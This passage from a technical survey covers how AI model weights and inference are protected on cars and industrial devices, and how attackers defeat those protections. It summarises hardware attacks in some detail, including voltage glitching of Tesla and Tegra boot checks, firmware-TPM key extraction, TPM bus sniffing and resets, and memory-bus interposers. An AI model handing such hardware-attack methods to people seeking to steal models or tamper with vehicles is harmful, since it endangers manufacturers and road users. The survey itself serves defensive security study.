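For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the GPU returns 51 instead of 50. With *s* = (1, 2), the left side is (63, 145) and the right side is (63, 143), which reveals the error. With *s* = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the error goes undetected, so the TEE must choose *s* at random and keep it secret. If it picks each entry from *m* possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*m*, and *k* independent tests reduce this to 1/*m*ᵏ. The weights do not change between runs, so the TEE can do part of the test in advance and store a short result in place of the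 weights. For the image model VGG16, this reduced memory use from 550 megabytes to 36.

To hide the input *x*, the TEE adds a random vector *r* that it uses only once. The GPU returns *W*(*x* + *r*) = *Wx* + *Wr*, and the TEE subtracts *Wr*, which it has calculated beforehand. Calculating *Wr* takes as much work as the layer itself, so this method helps only if the device has idle time to do it in.

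Slalom makes it very unlikely that a saboteur can use the GPU to insert a false result, but it does not prevent theft of the model, because the GPU needs *W* in readable form. Oesch and colleagues therefore treat verification and secrecy as separate goals. This exposure did not matter to Tramèr and Boneh, who wanted to protect a cloud customer's data on a server that already had the model, but it is a serious problem if the attacker owns the car.

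Other designs also disguise the weights. The TEE might shuffle and scale them before it gives them to the GPU, then undo the change in the result. Three papers from 2026 show that this protection is fragile. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* attacks systems that save time by reusing random values. If two values are disguised with the same random value *r*, subtracting one from the other removes the disguise, since (*x*₁ + *r*) − (*x*₂ + *r*) = *x*₁ − *x*₂. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* breaks a scheme called ArrowCloak. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* develops a systematic attack on the whole family of such schemes, along with two additions meant to resist it. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on such a disguise in a product with a long service life.

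### Encrypting only the most revealing weights

*TT-SEAL* (Min, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect a model's weights from an attacker who reads the memory chips outside the processor. Encrypting all the weights stored there would be safest, but the device has to decrypt them for every run. On the prototype, decryption took 58 per cent of the total time for ResNet-18, an image model, so TT-SEAL encrypts only some of the weights.

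TT-SEAL works on compressed models, in which a chain of small tables, called cores, replaces each large table of weights. Compression removes redundancy, so each remaining number reveals more about the model. An earlier method needed to encrypt only about half of an ordinary ResNet-18, but encrypting even 90 per cent of the compressed version was not enough. TT-SEAL measures how strongly each core affects the output, then looks for the smallest set of cores to encrypt that keeps an attacker's copy within three percentage points of the accuracy it would reach if every weight were secret.

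TT-SEAL needed to encrypt 4.89 per cent of ResNet-18's parameters to protect it. In one test, researchers used a copy of the model to create images meant to fool the original. The images fooled it 98.66 per cent of the time when the attacker could read the weights between the first and last layers, 6.61 per cent with TT-SEAL, and 6.42 per cent with full encryption.

These results are good, but the test was narrow. The prototype ran at 100 megahertz and classified tiny images from a standard research dataset. The simulated attackers filled in the encrypted weights with random numbers. The attackers simulated by Li and colleagues started from a public model instead, and that defeated the earlier partitions. TT-SEAL's design also treats everything on the main chip as trusted, so it does not address a compromised operating system.

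| Design | What an attacker can read | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ, by Mo and colleagues | Every layer outside the TEE | About 3 per cent more processor time with the last layer inside; up to ten times as much for a single run with as many layers as fit |
| TEESlice, by Li and colleagues | The public backbone | About a tenth of the computing cost of the alternatives |
| Slalom, by Tramèr and Boneh | All the weights | 6 to 20 times faster than running everything in the TEE, or 4 to 11 times with hidden inputs |
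| TT-SEAL, by Min and colleagues | 84 to 95 per cent of the parameters, depending on the model | Decryption takes 2 to 6 per cent of the running time, instead of 39 to 58 per cent |

Some designs require more work in advance so that the model runs faster. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI on mobile devices, reports that the TensorShield scheme runs up to 25 times faster than earlier TEE methods, with nearly the same protection as a fully shielded model. But the developer must first spend 23 to 85 minutes measuring the hardware, and then more time choosing which parts to protect.

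### Proving that the approved model ran

Even if the weights are secret, a brake controller cannot be sure that a result came from the model, because malware in the Normal World could ignore the model and report an empty road. A proof of execution prevents this by tying an output to one complete run of the approved code. The TEE signs the output together with the identity of the code, the verifier's challenge and any input the verifier supplied. It withholds the signature if another program interferes with the run.

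*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on a board with an Arm Cortex-M33 microcontroller running at 110 megahertz. The image model takes up 76 kilobytes, more than the 64 kilobytes of memory in the board's Secure World, so it runs in ordinary memory whose status the Secure World can change. Between runs, the Secure World marks that memory as secure so the operating system cannot access it. For each run, it disables interrupts so no other program can use the processor, opens the memory, lets the model run, and closes the memory again.

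The AI code never has access to the Secure World, so a bug in it does not expose the keys there. This arrangement also reduces the code inside the Secure World from 34,865 lines to 1,523. A run took 1,161.76 milliseconds, only 0.83 milliseconds longer than without this protection. Signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds, although any design that signs its results would need this extra time. The total of about 1.4 seconds is acceptable for a sensor that reports once a minute, but far too long for a car approaching a pedestrian.

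In the researchers' tests, an attempt to read the protected memory triggered a hardware fault, and the device rejected replayed requests. It also refused to run the model more often than the model's provider had authorised. This limit matters because an attacker can copy a model without reading its weights, by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them.

The design has several limits:

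- The device cannot respond to anything else while interrupts are off, which is more than a second per run. Many industrial controllers could not tolerate that.
- In the test, Kiri and colleagues encrypted only the last three layers, about half the model, so a thief can read the rest.
- They assume that the Secure World's code has no flaws, and they exclude side channels and fault injection.
- The proof covers the code that reads the camera, but it cannot show whether somebody held a misleading picture in front of the lens.

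### Following a program into the GPU

The microcontroller in that study does all its calculations on one processor core. A robot may run the model on a GPU instead, in which case a record of the main processor's operations covers only part of the computation.

Control-flow attestation produces such a record by tracing the path a program takes through its own code. A verifier compares this path with a map of permitted steps, which can reveal attacks that a hash cannot. For example, if a program copies too much data into a fixed space in memory, the excess may overwrite the address where the program should continue. Approved instructions then run in an unintended order, although every file still has the correct hash.

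Lindenmeier and colleagues explain that tracing only the main processor is not enough, because that processor handles a GPU program merely as data to copy and launch. Suppose a robot has two approved models, one for detecting obstacles and one for another task, and an attacker swaps them. Both files are unmodified and the main processor follows its usual path, but the robot no longer detects obstacles. Oesch and colleagues argue more generally that attestation measurements of the main processor provide no information about the accelerator.

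Each time the main program launches a GPU program, WarpGuard records where in the main program the launch occurred, which GPU program it started and with how many threads. It also traces the path the GPU program takes through its code. An NVIDIA GPU may run thousands of threads at once, but it executes them in groups of 32 that normally follow the same instructions, so one record per group is enough.

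Lindenmeier and colleagues tested it with eight AI models on a Jetson Orin Nano. Recording each function the GPU entered made the models 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. Recording each basic block, a short sequence of instructions without a branch, made them 15.5 to 120 times slower. The researchers call the overhead moderate, which is fair for MobileNet, which still processed about 105 images a second with function-level records, but not for the object detector YOLOv3-Tiny, which processed only 0.22 images a second with the more detailed records. At that rate, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would cover about 126 metres between results. Most of the delay comes from the software tools that insert the recording code. Tracing hardware keeps the overhead below 5 per cent on ordinary processors, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

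WarpGuard detected a known attack that diverted a GPU program into a function it should never have entered. The researchers only argue that it would detect a swapped model, and a person using the prototype would still have to compare the launch records with the rules. The prototype also collects the main processor's trace but doesn't check it. A hijacked GPU program might be able to overwrite its own records before the main processor collects them.

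WarpGuard also trusts the operating system and the GPU drivers, so it doesn't protect against a compromised operating system, which a TEE is meant to withstand. It would probably also miss a saboteur who raises the braking threshold, because the control program would still follow a permitted path.

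## Defeating the startup check

The fourth premise is that the hardware withstands a person who holds the device and can open, measure and modify it. Secure boot, sealing and attestation all depend on this premise because they work only if the first code the chip runs behaves as its manufacturer intended. Researchers have repeatedly made that code accept software it should have rejected, without forging a signature or guessing a key. They usually did this by briefly disturbing the chip during the check.

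### How a failed check becomes a passed one

A signature check has two parts. First, the processor verifies the signature mathematically, a step nobody knows a practical way to cheat. Then it continues or stops depending on the result. This second part can be a single instruction that jumps to the error routine if the verification failed.

A processor works reliably only within certain limits of voltage, clock speed, temperature and electromagnetic field. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) explains that if the voltage drops for a moment, the processor may calculate a wrong value, fail to store a result, or skip an instruction. Even when the startup check has correctly detected forged software, a processor that skips the jump to the error routine carries on with the next instruction, which starts that software.

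Most disturbances have no effect or crash the device, so attackers automate the process and restart the device after each failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attacker makes *r* attempts a second, the first success takes 1/(*pr*) seconds on average. A low success rate therefore gives little protection if the device restarts quickly. A disturbance that works 1 per cent of the time takes half a second on average at 200 attempts a second, while one that works 10 per cent of the time takes 3.3 seconds at three attempts a second.

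The startup check is a good target for fault injection because the device repeats the same steps every time it starts. One successful fault may also be enough, since a single fault suffices if it hits a decision on which other protections depend. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) makes this point and puts the price of equipment at tens of dollars for voltage faults and a few hundred for electromagnetic pulses, which can disturb a chip without touching its power supply.

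### Tesla's Autopilot computer

The most detailed example from a car involves attacking the computer that runs Tesla's driver-assistance models. *Back in the Driver's Seat* (CCC, 2023), which announces a talk by researchers from the Technical University of Berlin, reports that they used voltage faults to gain full control of the computer's operating system. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes the attack on Hardware 4, the version Tesla introduced in 2023.

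Hardware 4 has two copies of a chip that Tesla designed. Each contains main processor cores that run Linux, a neural network accelerator, and several smaller processors, including one for security and one for safety. At startup, the boot ROM reads Tesla's root certificate from a separate memory chip and compares the certificate's hash with the approved value. In the chain of signatures that follows, the root certificate authenticates an issuing authority, which authenticates the certificate that signs firmware, which authenticates the first bootloader. Later stages check the software for the other processors.

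The researchers replaced the root certificate with their own and signed modified software to match. The chip would normally reject the new certificate because its hash is wrong, but a well-timed drop in voltage made the chip accept it. The later checks then passed without further interference because the signatures were valid under the false root.

On one chip, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. The test ran for half an hour at 33.38 attempts a second, so a success took about 6.2 seconds on average. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding within 30 seconds.

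These figures exclude preparation. The researchers first had to open the computer, study its circuits, remove components and find the right timing. Another chip might respond differently, but much of this work is needed only once for each type of computer. Hardware 4 was not much harder to attack than Hardware 3, from 2019. The researchers had to remove more components but found no new defence against faults.

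### A model key that passed through ordinary memory

Tesla also encrypts the weights of its models. Kühnapfel and colleagues reconstructed the scheme, which is a rare published example of model release in a production car:

1. The Autopilot computer downloads the encrypted weights from Tesla's server.
2. The server sends the weight-encryption key in a signed message that only this computer can decrypt.
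3. The safety processor checks Tesla's signature and decrypts the key.
4. The computer encrypts the key again, this time with a key tied to its own chip, and stores it.
5. To run a model, the computer loads the encrypted weights into the accelerator's secure memory and decrypts them there.

The decrypted weights never leave the accelerator's secure memory. In this respect the scheme is stronger than designs that leave the accelerator unprotected.

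The third step is the weak point because it leaves the decrypted weight-encryption key in the safety processor's memory. An attacker who has defeated the startup check can run code on that processor, copy the key, and decrypt the weights on another computer without reading the accelerator's secure memory.

| Key | Purpose | Result of the attack on Hardware 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Identifies the computer to Tesla's servers | Extractable |
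| Weight-encryption key | Decrypts the models | Extractable |
| Storage key | Encrypts the computer's flash storage | Possibly extractable; the researchers were unsure |
| The chip's root keys | Produce or protect other keys | Appeared safe |

The root keys probably survived because they stay in hardware key slots in the chip's cryptographic engine. Software can tell the engine to use the key in a slot but cannot read the key. The board key and the weight-encryption key both pass through a processor's memory at some point. Kühnapfel and colleagues therefore recommend key slots wherever possible. An attacker who controls the computer can still use the keys in its slots, but only on that computer.

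The researchers saw benefits in the attack as well as a threat. The same protection that keeps competitors away from the models keeps accident investigators away from camera recordings and other sensor data. Full access also lets outsiders look for privacy violations and weaknesses in the models.

### What a stolen identity key does to attestation

A verifier trusts an attestation report because only the genuine device should be able to sign it. An attacker who has the private signing key can produce the same signature on a laptop.

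In the earlier example of the factory camera, the technician's modified kernel left the toy register at 3, and he could not change the signed value to the approved 73. With the camera's attestation key, he can sign 73 together with the verifier's latest nonce and attach the approved log. The identity is on the factory's list, the nonce is new, and the log matches the signed value, so every check passes. If he has also copied the camera's decryption key, he can open the model key that the server sends. He can repeat this for every new model until somebody revokes the camera's identity, and nothing in the reports shows that they should.

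Tesla's servers have already accepted stolen credentials. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack by most of the same researchers on the AMD-based infotainment computer of a Model 3. They extracted the credentials that identify the car and used them to reach server functions meant for cars. Hackaday's *Jailbreaking Tesla Infotainment Systems* (2023) points out that an owner could use such credentials to move a car's identity to another computer without Tesla's help. Independent repair shops could benefit from this, as could someone trying to impersonate the car.

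A voltage fault lasts only until the next restart, so Werling and colleagues had to repeat theirs each time the infotainment computer started. They report that Tesla was "relieved" about this. Tesla did not comment on the stolen credentials, which can still be used after the car restarts with approved software.

An identity that depends on the software would be harder to steal in this way. According to Kühnapfel and colleagues, the Autopilot computer derives its board key from a secret in the chip and a stored seed, without using a hash of the running software. Under DICE, the method that combines a device secret with a measurement of the firmware, the disturbed chip would still measure the modified bootloader and derive a different identity. The attacker would probably need a second fault, for example to skip the instruction that blocks access to the device secret. Bittner and colleagues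 recount similar attacks on the Tegra X1, the NVIDIA chip in the Nintendo Switch, in which several researchers used voltage faults to skip the instruction that prevents software from reading the boot ROM.

### A hidden bootloader in the Tegra X2

Bittner and colleagues examined the Tegra X2 to find out whether the weakness in its predecessor, the Tegra X1, was an accident. NVIDIA introduced the X2 in 2016, and earlier Tesla Autopilot computers and Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems used it.

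The chip's boot ROM contains a second bootloader for NVIDIA's own tests, which runs any code sent over a serial connection without checking for a signature. Fuses disable this bootloader in finished products, but the boot ROM has to read them to determine whether to skip it. The researchers re-enabled the bootloader by causing a voltage fault during that check. Their automated search took about eight hours to produce its first successes. Once they knew the timing, the attack worked in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two.

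They could then read the whole boot ROM and the keys that decrypt the next stage. Patents and published code suggest that the ROM also has room for 63 keys, one for each manufacturer that wants to send secrets safely to an outside factory. The ROM is part of the chip's design, so any such key would be the same in every Tegra X2, and one captured board could expose it for all of them. This is the worst case in the earlier calculation of cost per victim.

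NVIDIA repeated the experiment and confirmed the weakness in this chip and its predecessors. It said that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures.

### Reading the secrets of a firmware TPM

A TPM's release rule is also a software check. When a TPM seals a model's key, it encrypts the key with its own storage keys, and it later checks the PCRs before releasing it. The approved PCR values are not part of the encryption, so someone who obtains the storage keys can decrypt the model's key whatever the PCRs contain.

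In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) did this with the firmware TPM in AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. A voltage fault let them run their own code on the security processor inside the main chip and obtain a value derived from the processor's unique secret. They used that value to calculate the TPM's storage keys. The equipment cost less than 200 dollars, and with practice the attack took two to three hours on a new device. After that, reading the TPM's latest contents took about 15 minutes. The credentials from the Model 3 were extracted in the same way.

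Once a thief has copied a TPM's contents, a PIN helps only if the encryption key depends on it. Even then, the thief can guess the PIN on his own computer, without the TPM's limit on wrong guesses. For BitLocker, Jacob and colleagues estimate that a four-digit PIN would last half a second, compared with three and a half days on a TPM that still enforces its limit. A 20-character password of the kind people typically choose would last about two years, and a random one far longer. The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll did not use the PIN in the encryption at all, so a thief with the TPM's contents did not need to guess it.

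When a factory gateway restarts by itself, no one is there to type a passphrase, but a server can supply a token instead, as in the 2023 prototype by Röckl and colleagues.

Jacob and colleagues mostly recommend discrete TPMs, because they knew of no attack that had extracted the entire contents of one. But for devices that release a key automatically with no second factor, they consider the firmware TPM safer, because eavesdropping on the wires to a discrete chip is easier than their attack on the firmware TPM.

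In the earlier fleet example, breaking into one device cost 200,000 euros. Breaking a firmware TPM on a well-studied processor evidently costs far less. Breier and Hou distinguish between the first attacker, who may need weeks or months to develop a method, and followers, who need only the published procedure and similar equipment. Cars stay in use long enough that manufacturers should expect followers.

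### Faults that software can cause

Attackers can cause some faults without physical access. Modern processors let software change their speed and voltage to save energy, and malicious software can set them to values that cause errors.

*CLKSCREW* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017) demonstrated this on Android devices with Arm processors. A malicious driver in the operating system extracted keys from TrustZone. It also defeated a signature check, so that TrustZone loaded code the researchers had signed themselves.

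In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues attacked Intel's SGX by briefly lowering the processor's voltage. Multiplication and encryption inside the protected region then gave wrong results, which the researchers used to reconstruct secret keys. SGX's encryption and authentication of data in memory did not prevent this because the errors occurred inside the processor, before the results reached memory. The attack worked on every SGX-capable Intel Core processor they tested from the Skylake generation onwards.

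Neither result necessarily applies to a car or a factory. CLKSCREW concerned particular phone chips, and Breier and Hou note that researchers have shown such attacks mostly on platforms other than automotive microcontrollers. A control unit is at risk from these attacks if compromised software can reach its voltage or clock controls. The consequences would then be worse than for a fault that needs wires, because an attacker can deliver the software to many devices over a network.

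### Flaws that need no fault

A startup check can also fail because of a bug in its own code. The boot ROM in AMD's Zen 1 and Zen+ processors had a programming error that let a prepared file take control of the security processor. Jacob and colleagues think an opportunistic thief could carry out this attack, because it requires only write access to a memory chip on the circuit board, which software can sometimes provide.

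The Siemens S7-1500, a widely used family of programmable logic controllers, had a more basic weakness. In January 2023 Red Balloon Security disclosed that more than 100 models lacked an unchangeable root of trust in hardware (CVE-2022-38773). The controllers could not reliably verify their startup software, so someone with physical access could replace it and run other code.

Starbleed affected field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures by loading a file called a bitstream. Some manufacturers use FPGAs as AI accelerators. Oesch and colleagues describe how the attack let people read and forge encrypted bitstreams on Xilinx's 7-Series and Virtex-6 chips using only the configuration interface. The chips decrypted a bitstream before they finished checking that it was genuine, and an attacker could make them reveal its contents in that interval. The key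 for the authenticity check was inside the encrypted file, so an attacker who could read the file could also forge one.

Even a secure bitstream would not protect every model on such a chip. Oesch and colleagues point out that weights often arrive separately from external memory and need their own encryption.

The table shows how manufacturers responded to these weaknesses and what they cannot repair.

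| Weakness | What the manufacturer changed | What remains in devices already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Tegra X2 | Countermeasures in all newer Tegra chips, according to NVIDIA | The vulnerable decision in the boot ROM; resin and metal shields only make the circuit harder to reach |
| AMD firmware TPM, Zen 2 and Zen 3 | Nothing effective by 2023; a remedy requires new hardware or a new boot ROM | The fault, and a chip secret that nobody can replace after a theft |
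| AMD boot ROM, Zen 1 and Zen+ | Corrected in later generations and in the Zen 1 chip that Tesla uses | The error in processors made before the correction |
| Plundervolt | Updates that disable software control of the voltage, with attestation to confirm it | Voltage changes from outside the processor |
| Siemens S7-1500 | New hardware versions of several models | Older controllers, for which no update can supply a root of trust |
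| Starbleed | A different design in the newer UltraScale chips | The flaw in all 7-Series and Virtex-6 chips |

Stopping software from setting unsafe combinations of speed and voltage would prevent CLKSCREW. Tang and colleagues treat this as a design problem and ask engineers to re-examine energy management generally.

Manufacturers can sometimes protect a particular function even if they cannot repair the chip. Werling and colleagues used their control of the infotainment computer to try to activate rear seat heaters that the owner had not paid for. Tesla told them that since software release 2022.44, a separate computer has checked that this setting has a valid signature, so the fault still works but no longer unlocks the heaters.

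### Repeating the check

The simplest countermeasure is to make the decision more than once. Suppose an attacker has to disturb each comparison separately, and each attempt is independent and succeeds as often as on Hardware 4. Two comparisons would reduce the success rate to about one in 42,000 and raise the mean wait from six seconds to 21 minutes. Three would raise it to about three days.

An attacker who owns the car may be willing to spend three days on it. Breier and Hou cite a 2018 attack on an instrument cluster in which researchers extracted the complete firmware after about three days and 300,000 attempts. But the calculation leaves out the search for the right timing, which becomes much harder when two faults have to succeed before the attacker sees any result. Even so, Bittner and colleagues cite a successful attack with multiple faults on the bootloader of a common microcontroller.

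Programmers can also represent "yes" and "no" by numbers that differ in many bits, so that one flipped bit cannot change the answer. A counter can confirm that the program has completed every required step. Bittner and colleagues found most of these measures in leaked source code for an improved version of the Tegra X1, but not in the Tegra X2. NVIDIA therefore seems to have known about them by the time it made the improved chip.

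Measures against accidental errors are not enough to stop deliberate attacks. Many safety-critical car chips run the same program on two processor cores and compare the results, which catches random faults well. Breier and Hou report successful fault attacks even on such chips with the highest automotive safety rating. They also cite a test in which single-bit parity, a common way of detecting a changed bit, was ineffective against laser faults because the laser typically flipped several neighbouring bits at once.

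### Voltage sensors and key slots

A voltage sensor can detect a sudden drop and reset the chip before it acts on a wrong result. NVIDIA has patented a design in which circuits with separate power supplies monitor one another, so one disturbance is less likely to disrupt them all. Bittner and colleagues think this is promising but warn that a given sensor may miss some disturbances. Intel has added fault-detection circuits to the part of its processors that runs its firmware TPM. Jacob and colleagues welcome this, but they attacked AMD's processors and have no results on how well Intel's circuits work.

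A sensor that watches the power supply may also miss faults from other sources. Pozzobon (2023) used electromagnetic pulses to attack Volkswagen and BMW gateways, the computers that route messages between a car's internal networks. The attack required no changes to the hardware, and even with randomly chosen settings it let the attacker run code in a reasonable time. According to Breier and Hou, it defeated the signature check during a software update and exposed firmware and secrets.

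Key slots have the best practical evidence, since the root keys on Hardware 4 appeared to survive a complete takeover of the startup process. But a flaw in a slot's interface can still expose the key. AMD's cryptographic engine kept the chip's 16-byte secret in memory that software could not read. In Zen 2 and earlier processors, however, software could make the engine use a key that lay partly inside this memory and partly outside it. Jacob and colleagues could therefore work out the secret one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128.

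Zen 3 blocks this method, but the researchers still succeeded by having the engine perform the first step of the key calculation and copying the result, which was all they needed. A key slot therefore protects a secret only if the engine never outputs anything equally useful to an attacker.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer results do not suggest that carmakers have solved the problem. In August 2025 the Berlin group presented *Three Glitches to Rule One Car* (Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, 2025), an attack on an electric car's computer. According to Breier and Hou, voltage faults defeated two of the computer's three subsystems and an electromagnetic fault defeated the third. *Keyless Entry* (2025) uses electromagnetic faults to attack a protected area of flash storage chips instead of the processor. Devices can use this area for rollback protection.

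Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components from 2008 to 2025. In seven, the attackers got in through a debug, programming, startup, diagnostic or update function, and five of those seven used a fault to overturn a decision. Eight of the ten attacks either exposed a secret or firmware shared by many vehicles or defeated a protection that others depended on. In all ten, the researchers had the hardware in their possession, as would an owner or someone who buys a spare part.

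The sample is weak evidence of how often such attacks fail, because Breier and Hou chose only successful ones and researchers have less reason to publish failed attempts on well-designed chips. Some current chips may resist these methods well, but published research gives buyers little help in identifying them.

Breier and Hou do not accept a supplier's description as evidence that a countermeasure works. For a startup check whose failure could cause serious harm, they require a fault-injection test on hardware and firmware representative of the finished product, with the success rate reported. Oesch and colleagues, discussing side channels, add that testers should adapt the attack to the defence, because the failure of a simple attack proves little. Until a car maker has such results, it should assess a chip with voltage sensors as if the sensors were not there.

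## Keys and models that leak from an intact system

An attacker can extract secrets from a system whose software is unchanged and passes every startup check. He can record them as they travel between two chips, or work them out from the power a processor draws and the radio waves it emits. The fourth premise requires the hardware to withstand someone who can measure it, so these leaks count against the hardware as much as a skipped signature check does.

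### An industrial computer that sent its key in the clear

The UC-1222A is an industrial computer from the Taiwanese company Moxa that a factory could use as a gateway. It encrypts its storage, and its TPM seals the disk key to approved PCR values. The TPM is a separate chip that communicates with the processor over the few wires of an SPI bus.

The TPM enforced this policy correctly but then sent the key to the processor unencrypted. Someone who opened the case and attached equipment to the bus could record the key and decrypt the storage later. The computer ran its approved software throughout, so sealing did not prevent this attack.

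INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0714* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 7.0 out of 10. The attacker needs suitable equipment and time to capture and analyse the signals, so brief or opportunistic access is not enough. A passer-by in the factory would probably fail, but a contractor who swaps the gateway during a repair and takes the old one home would have enough time.

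Moxa tried to fix the flaw by encrypting the TPM's messages. Moxa's *CVE-2026-9266*, an advisory of 12 June 2026, states that this encryption gave "no effective protection" because its configuration lacked a necessary step. An attacker could still work out the disk key from the recorded messages. The failed fix affected nine product series, and Moxa credits Cyloq with reporting it. *CVE-2026-9266 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), shows a score of 7.0, but Moxa assigned that score and the entry had no separate NVD assessment.

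Customers can install a corrected Linux kernel on eight of the nine series. Moxa offers no update for the ninth, the V2406C, and advises customers to keep the computer where they control physical access. The advice is sensible, but the main reason to encrypt the disk was to protect it from people with physical access.

If the gateway stores an AI model on that disk, the thief gets an exact copy of every weight. The key also lets the thief write to the disk, so unless another check covers the model file, he could replace the model with an altered one and return the gateway to the factory.

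### What an encrypted session needs

TPM 2.0 can encrypt the sensitive parts of its messages. However, the software on the processor has to request this, and sigma star warns that not all software does so by default. The processor and the TPM first open a session and calculate a shared key. In simplified form:

*K* = F(*s*, *n*₁, *n*₂)

F is a one-way function, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are random numbers that the two chips exchange openly, and *s* is a secret that the processor chooses and encrypts with the TPM's public key, so only the TPM can read it. If the software opens a session without a secret, *s* is empty, and an eavesdropper who has recorded *n*₁ and *n*₂ can calculate *K* and decrypt the messages on the bus. Moxa does not say which step its software omitted, but omitting the secret would explain the result.

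A secret *s* helps only if the public key used to encrypt it belongs to the TPM. An attacker can cut the wires between the processor and the TPM and insert a small device called an interposer. When the processor requests the TPM's public key, the interposer sends its own. It can then decrypt *s*, open a second session with the real TPM, and read everything it passes between them, even though both sessions are encrypted.

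The processor must therefore authenticate the TPM first, by checking its key against the manufacturer's certificate. One check may not be enough, because an attacker can keep the interposer inactive until the check has passed. The TPM cannot authenticate the processor, because it is a passive device that carries out any command with the correct authorisation value, whoever sends it.

### Restarting the TPM alone

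The TPM normally restarts with the rest of the computer, but an attacker with access to the circuit board can reset it while the processor keeps running.

In the earlier toy example, an altered kernel left the register at 3. The attacker resets the TPM, which returns the register to 0, and then sends the measurements of an approved startup: 17, 42 and 8. The register now holds 73, so the TPM releases the key even though the computer is still running the altered kernel. A stronger hash function would not help, because the measurements of approved software are not secret. If releasing the key also required a PIN or a token from a server, the attacker would still need to obtain it.

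sigma star warns that a malicious program can do the same on a running computer if it manages to reset the TPM. Someone could also desolder the TPM and repeat the measurements on another circuit board, although the company considers this extremely difficult.

Since version 6.10, the Linux kernel has been able to detect TPM resets and interposers. A TPM derives its main keys from stored random values called seeds, one of which, the null seed, changes at every reset. The bootloader can pass the kernel the name of a key derived from this seed. If someone has reset the TPM since then, that key no longer exists, and the kernel detects the reset. Another program can then use the TPM's certificate to confirm that the key came from the real TPM. If this check succeeds, no interposer was present during startup.

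The device should finish this confirmation before it requests the disk key, because a warning issued after an interposer has copied the key is too late to protect it. As of January 2026, systemd's disk-encryption component did not support this confirmation.

### Moving the TPM into the processor

A firmware TPM has no external wires to intercept, which is why Jacob and colleagues preferred it for devices that release a key automatically.

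However, a firmware TPM is only as secure as the protected region, or TEE, it runs in, and one flaw there can expose all its keys. Attackers can also recover keys by timing the TPM's operations, as in the TPM-FAIL attack that sigma star cites. A firmware TPM also has to save its data in flash memory outside the processor, encrypted with a key that only the TEE can derive. The official version of OP-TEE usually has a secure way to do this on the chips it supports, but the modified versions that some chip vendors supply do not always have one.

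Discrete TPMs have also had serious flaws. The ROCA vulnerability, disclosed in 2017, caused millions of Infineon chips to generate weak RSA keys.

With either type of TPM, the disk key stays in the computer's main memory while the disk is in use. Memory chips keep their contents for a short time after losing power, so an attacker may be able to restart the computer and read the key (a cold boot attack). The model is often in the same memory, and it reaches the processor over another set of wires.

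### Reading encrypted memory

Some TEEs encrypt everything they write to the memory chips, but this does not necessarily stop an eavesdropper. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed this in *TEE.fail* (October 2025) by placing an interposer between a server's processor and one of its DDR5 memory modules. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around 170,000 dollars, but they spent less than 1,000 dollars by using second-hand parts and an outdated signal analyser.

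The researchers got around the encryption without breaking it. It is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted block. When Intel's attestation software signs a report, it uses the digits of its secret key to look up values in a table. Suppose the table has four entries, numbered 0 to 3, and the attacker has learned that their encrypted forms are A, B, C and D. If the attacker then sees B, D and A, the key contains the digits 1, 3 and 0. The researchers needed to observe only one signing operation to recover the key.

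The attacker also has to control the operating system to steer the right data to the memory module with the interposer. The code inside the TEE is still intact, although the system as a whole is not, and a TEE is supposed to withstand a hostile operating system.

The Intel machines were fully updated, and Intel's attestation system rated them as trustworthy. With a stolen key, the researchers could sign a report for any software on any computer, even one without a TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting evidence from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran programs without protection. AMD's newest server TEE leaked signing keys too. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from other software, but someone connected to the memory bus can still read the encrypted data.

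Intel chose deterministic encryption so that it could protect more memory. Its earlier TEE for PCs used a stronger method but protected at most 512 megabytes, while the server version covers up to a terabyte with weaker guarantees. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption of existing processors with an update. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* describes two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which also used an interposer but worked only with older DDR4 memory.

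### "Tamper-proof" and "out of scope"

Intel and AMD responded to all three attacks by saying that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks. RAND's guide takes its "tamper-proof" claim from Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets. The same page of the guide lists Intel's and AMD's TEEs among the products to consider, so a reader could easily apply the claim to chips whose makers explicitly reject it.

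Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. According to Chuang and colleagues, the makers designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator provides the locks and guards, but many customers use them because they don't trust the operator. A car maker that relied on such a TEE to keep its model from the car's owner would be making the same mistake.

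Some customers have responded by accepting only processors that they know to be in a secure location. This can work for a cloud service but not for a car, which is usually parked in its owner's driveway.

### Which edge devices share the weakness

The TEE.fail tests covered servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. A factory that runs its AI on such a server has the same weakness as a data centre and fewer guards. There appears to be no public list of smaller edge chips that use the same kind of encryption, and no published test has applied TEE.fail to a vehicle computer.

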